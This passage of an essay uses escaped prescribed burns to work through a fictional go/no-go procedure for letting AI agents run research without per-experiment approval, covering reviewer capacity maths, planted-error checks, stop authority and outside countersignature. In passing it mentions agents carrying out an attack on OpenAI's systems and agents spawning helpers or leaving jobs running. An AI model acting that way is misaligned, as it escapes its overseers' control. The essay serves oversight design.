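The comparison uses these fires because they escaped, and thousands of burns with the same faults may have gone well. The cases can therefore show what the usual checks may miss, but not how often a missed fault leads to an escape.

Hindsight bias is a smaller problem where the evidence existed before ignition. On the morning of the Las Dispensas burn, someone could have found out about the forecast, the light fuel at the test site, the debris along the lines and the training meeting in Taos. The lessons about limits, tests and reserves rest on such facts. The claim that pressure to burn distorted the staff's judgement deserves less weight because it relies much more on what people said after the fire had destroyed hundreds of buildings.

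Another objection is that most burns succeed and prevent worse fires. While the Hermits Peak Fire was still under review, a Forest Service spokesperson called such escapes rare and defended burning as a necessary risk, according to Source New Mexico's *U.S. Forest Service defends prescribed burn that caused Hermits Peak fire*. She was right that escapes are rare, and the record supports a large burning programme. But the argument depends on two facts about forests. Fuel builds up if nobody burns it, and thousands of earlier burns show roughly how much harm the programme does.

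AI research has no such record. Chips may be its counterpart to fuel, because if companies kept buying them while research stood still, progress could be more abrupt when it resumed. That would be a reason to automate research early and in small steps, much as foresters prefer frequent small fires. But nobody has measured this build-up the way foresters measure fuel, and companies could limit it by buying fewer chips. A better argument for going ahead is that delay would postpone benefits such as new medicines, but that argument supports AI research in general and doesn't show that a particular step is safe this month.

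The hardest objection to answer is that a rival will start the process anyway. Fire crews act first for a similar reason when they burn the ground ahead of a wildfire to leave it no fuel. But a company that automates its research first does not use up anything its rivals need, and what it learns may help them, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Being first would reduce the danger only if the leader used some of its lead for safety, which at some stage means going more slowly than it could.

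Companies find it hard to slow down alone. Brinsa noted that in September Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Two months later, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that his own company's pace had roughly doubled. His call is consistent with that finding if he meant that all the companies should slow down together. Slowing down together is also the best response to the objection.

If a rival is certain to go ahead, a company can't prevent the process from starting by refusing to take part. It still has to decide how to test its own model, how many changes its reviewers can handle and whom it will call if something goes wrong. A burn boss whose neighbour is also lighting fires has an extra reason to confirm that reserves are available, because both may be counting on the same fire engine.

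## A worked go/no-go decision for one stage of automated AI research

Suppose an AI company's agents already write code and run experiments, but a researcher has to approve each experiment first. The head of research wants to let the agents choose and run experiments for a week without those approvals. The company, its staff and its figures are fictional. This section works through the decision to test whether the lessons from escaped burns are specific enough to use in a particular case.

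The agents will work only on making small models cheaper to train, and the company won't put anything they produce into a model it plans to release. They may build on their own changes straight away. Reviewers check each consequential change within a day, meaning any change that alters shared code, training data, the scoring of tests or what the agents may do next. If the reviewers fall behind, the agents will keep building on changes that nobody has checked.

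### The plan

| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether agents choose experiments as well as researchers do. Three researchers will rate 50 experiments from each group without knowing who chose them. |
| Limits | At most 600 consequential changes a day. Reviewers must catch at least 16 of the 20 errors that the company plants each day. |
| Trial | Two days with the same model, permissions and number of agents, on a copy of the company's code. |
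| Authorisation | Seven days, for one version of the model. It lapses if the run has not begun within three days of the signature. |
| Who can stop the run | The run lead, the head of review or the safety officer, each acting alone. All three must agree to a restart. |
| Standby | Ten more reviewers, and two engineers who can repair the code without AI. No other run may count on them. |
| After the run | Reviewers clear the queue before anyone uses the results. Engineers look for jobs the agents left running. Someone outside the team repeats a sample of the experiments after a week and again after a month. |

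The plan gives the name and telephone number of everyone it relies on.

Because the company works on a copy of the code, it can run its trial at full size, which a burn crew cannot do with a forest. But two days is too short to measure how quickly the agents' output grows. If daily counts vary by about 5% for ordinary reasons, the company can't reliably tell growth of 5% a day from growth of 15%.

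Restarting is harder than stopping because the first repair may not work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI had to pause training again in September 2026 because the security upgrades it made after its agents' attack in July were insufficient.

The checks after the run have a precedent in Minnesota DNR's *Go/No Go Checklist* (2020), a form for prescribed burns. Unlike the federal checklist, it continues past ignition to cover mop-up, night patrol and shifts on the following days.

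### How soon the reviewers fall behind

The agents start at 400 consequential changes a day, and the number grows by 10% a day. After t days they are making 400 × 1.1^t changes a day. The company has 50 reviewers who can each check 12 changes a day, so they reach their limit when

400 × 1.1^t = 600

t = ln 1.5 / ln 1.1 ≈ 4.3 days

Stopping the agents takes two days. The company can cut the power to its chips in minutes, but first someone has to notice the count, reach a manager and get a decision, and then engineers have to end long experiments without damaging the shared code. Meanwhile, the agents keep working and speeding up. The run lead therefore has to begin stopping them at 600/1.1² ≈ 496 changes a day, which they reach about 2.3 days into a run meant to last a week.

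Even that is too late if the company counts changes only once a day. The count would be 484 after two days, just below the trigger, and 532 after three. By the time the agents stopped two days later, they would be making 644 changes a day. Because a daily count can be up to a day late, the trigger has to allow for three days of growth instead of two. That lowers it to about 451.

The company would miss the problem if it looked only at weekly totals. The agents would make about 3,800 changes in seven days, and the reviewers could check 4,200. But the reviewers can't use spare hours on Monday to check changes the agents make on Sunday, so the week would end with a backlog of about 150 changes, which they could clear in a few hours. If the company then renewed the run because the first week had gone well, the agents would make about 7,400 changes in the second week, and the reviewers could still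 check only 4,200.

The next table gives the trigger for different growth rates and stopping times, and how long the agents take to reach it. The table assumes a continuous count.

| Daily growth | Limit passed after | Trigger if stopping takes 1 day | Trigger if it takes 2 days | Trigger if it takes 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 days | 571 (7.3 days) | 544 (6.3 days) | 494 (4.3 days) |
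| 10% | 4.3 days | 545 (3.3 days) | 496 (2.3 days) | 410 (0.3 days) |
| 20% | 2.2 days | 500 (1.2 days) | 417 (0.2 days) | 289 (before the start) |

Cutting growth from 10% to 5% gives the company four more days before it has to act. Cutting the stopping time from two days to one gives it only one more day, but may be easier, since most of that time is people waiting for one another. At 10% growth, adding the ten reviewers on standby would raise the limit to 720 and delay the overload by less than two days.

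The 600 is the least reliable number in the calculation. It depends on reviewers spending half an hour on each change, and reviewers under pressure can approve more by reading less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that received a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

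That company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, so quality did not collapse, though He and colleagues warned that this measure misses many defects. A company that counted only approvals would have concluded that its reviewers were keeping up. The plan uses planted errors to measure whether reviewers are still reading.

### The checklist

On the morning of the run, the run lead has to answer "yes" to every question and attach the evidence.

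| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Are the model, its tools and permissions, the number of agents and the review staff the same as when the head of research approved the plan? | Automatic comparison of today's settings and staff list with the plan |
| Is the authorisation still valid, and does it name this model? | The signed form |
| Did the trial match the run, and did it meet pass marks set beforehand? | Trial log, and pass marks with an earlier date |
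| Will the agents stay within the reviewers' limit until someone can stop them? | The capacity calculation, redone with today's numbers, and a review rota that includes the weekend |
| Are the reviewers finding errors? | Yesterday's result on the planted errors |
| Can staff stop the agents as quickly as the plan assumes? | A timed drill from the past week |
| Are the standby staff free? | Confirmation from each of them this morning |
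| Can the people responsible explain the agents' work without help from AI? | An oral examination by someone outside the team |
| Has everyone had a chance to object in private, and has each objection had an answer? | Written replies |

Unlike the burn checklist, the company's list has no exception for changes that someone considers harmless. It also includes the capacity calculation, which tests whether the plan itself is adequate.

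The oral examination comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). An independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain its design and how it works, as in a thesis defence. They don't have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands. If they fail, work on that piece stops, and so does any release that depends on it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work that Claude "leads", in Anthropic's sense, without understanding it. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. The audits are still a proposal, and there are no results yet on how well they work.

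The private objections are adapted from a line on Minnesota's form, where the burn boss asks crew members whether they want to turn down the assignment. At Las Dispensas, several people had doubts but accepted their assignments.

### Two Mondays

The head of research's first draft fails the checklist because, at 10% growth, the run would have to start shutting down on the third day. Much of the growth comes from agents starting helper agents. She fixes the total number of agents, and growth falls to about 5% a day in a new trial. At that rate, the agents would be making 563 changes a day after a full week. Stopping takes two days, so the run lead must begin on Saturday to have the agents off by the following Monday. On Saturday the count would be 511, below the trigger of 518 for a daily count. Because the trial may have underestimated the growth, the run lead will recalculate the trigger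 every day.

The reviewers catch 18 of the 20 planted errors. The drill takes a day and a half, and all the standby staff answer the phone. The one objection, about Sunday cover, leads to a change in the rota. The answer to every go/no-go question is "yes", so the run goes ahead.

In the other version, the head of research signs the same plan on a Friday. On Saturday, engineers move the agents to a new model, which makes 460 changes a day on the copy of the code. On Sunday, a manager lends eight reviewers to a product launch, and the limit falls from 600 to 504.

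On Monday morning the reviewers can still handle the day's work, since 460 is less than 504. The chips are reserved and everyone is ready. Someone argues that the plan needs no amendment because the new model makes fewer mistakes. But even at 5% growth a day, the agents would pass the limit after 1.9 days, and stopping them takes two, so the run would start already past its trigger. Either change alone would have left more than four and a half days. Nobody knows how fast the new model's work will grow, because the trial used the old model.

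The run lead answers "no" to the questions about changed conditions, the authorisation, the trial and the capacity calculation. The company has to bring back the reviewers or reduce the number of agents, then repeat the trial and get a new signature, which delays the stage by about a week.

### When checklists work

The second Monday ends well only if the run lead fills in the form honestly while colleagues wait. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

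An early study of surgical checklists found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. The results were much weaker when hospitals throughout Ontario adopted checklists. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before adoption with a similar number afterwards, at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance, and complications hardly changed. The true fall in deaths could have been as large as about a fifth, but the study ruled out anything like the near-halving in the early study. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, so they had fewer deaths to prevent.

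Supporters of the checklist blamed the hospitals. A clinical director of Scotland's health service said in Global News' *No gains from use of safe surgery checklist in Ont., study suggests* that Ontario had not introduced the checklist properly. He pointed to a 23% fall in surgical deaths in Scotland, but that is weak evidence for the checklist because Scotland used it alongside other measures.

A checklist can become a formality. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video recordings of 45 operations in Copenhagen with the patients' records. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% on video. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so they may have missed some silent checks, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In nine operations,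 staff skipped the final stage. The AI company's equivalent is the checks after the run, when people want to move on to the results.

*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) explains part of the problem. The person who reports that a team completed the checklist usually belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good compliance. The paper also discusses a Belgian study in which more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* (Gillespie and Marshall, 2015), a review of 35 studies, found that staff were more likely to keep using a checklist when doctors led its introduction and helped adapt it to their work. Those studies followed staff for a year at most.

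The fictional company should therefore have its researchers and reviewers help write the checklist. But people who can adapt a checklist can also weaken it, so the company might follow the rule for prescribed burns and let them add questions but not remove any. As far as possible, the evidence should come from logs, drills and people outside the team, not from the run lead ticking boxes.

If every answer on the checklist is "yes" for a year, it may mean that every run was sound or that nobody is reading the questions. The company can find out by occasionally planting a fault, such as the wrong model version in the settings, and seeing whether the run lead refuses to start the run.

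### What the procedure would miss

Several failures at the fires would have produced a "no", including the new debris, the unrepresentative test fire and the distant reserves at Las Dispensas. At Cerro Grande, calling each member of the next day's crew before ignition would have revealed that nobody had put them on standby.

An error in the calculation method could still get through, as it did at Las Dispensas, where the plan listed 22.8 chains of fireline an hour when at least 48 were needed. The company's calculation assumes that all changes are equally hard to check. If the agents' changes became twice as long, the reviewers' limit would fall to about 300, but the form would still show 600. The planted errors might reveal this, but only if some were in the longest changes.

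The procedure also does little about a single serious act. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the July attack caught OpenAI's officials unaware. An attack like that would barely affect a daily count of changes. Reviewers would also miss some ordinary mistakes. At 5% growth, the agents would make about 3,260 changes in the week. If 1% contained a serious error and reviewers caught 90% of those, about three would remain, and the agents might have built on them for days.

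### The cost of false stops

Rules that stop work will sometimes stop it for no good reason. Suppose the reviewers are doing well and catch 90% of errors on average. By chance, they will still catch fewer than 16 of the 20 planted errors on about 4% of days. Over seven days, the probability of at least one false stop is about 27%. A team that had to halt healthy runs that often would soon ask for a lower pass mark.

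Requiring a second batch of 20 errors before any stop would reduce that to about 1% a week, but it would be slightly less safe. If the reviewers' real success rate had slipped to 60%, the company would notice on the first day 90% of the time instead of 95%.

Stopping one kind of work doesn't have to leave chips idle. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to that class of model fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The fictional company might therefore lose a few days on one project and little of its total research. But this also limits the benefit of stopping, because the research may continue elsewhere under weaker rules. The plan should specify what staff may do with the chips after a stop.

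### Who could enforce it

The run lead works for the head of research, who wants the run to happen. The safety officer is in a stronger position if he reports to the board and his pay doesn't depend on the launch. Even then, the board could replace him or abandon the procedure if a rival releases a better model.

OpenAI's chief scientist has called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Neither statement gives anyone outside a company the authority to refuse a particular run.

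The company could give an outside assessor some of that authority by making the authorisation lapse unless the assessor countersigns it. This is stronger than a right to object, because the run ends if the assessor does nothing, and managers who wanted to continue would have to break their own rule. The company could also write the procedure into its safety framework, in which case starting the run on the second Monday could breach California's law on frontier AI. The company could still change the framework first, but it would have to do so publicly.
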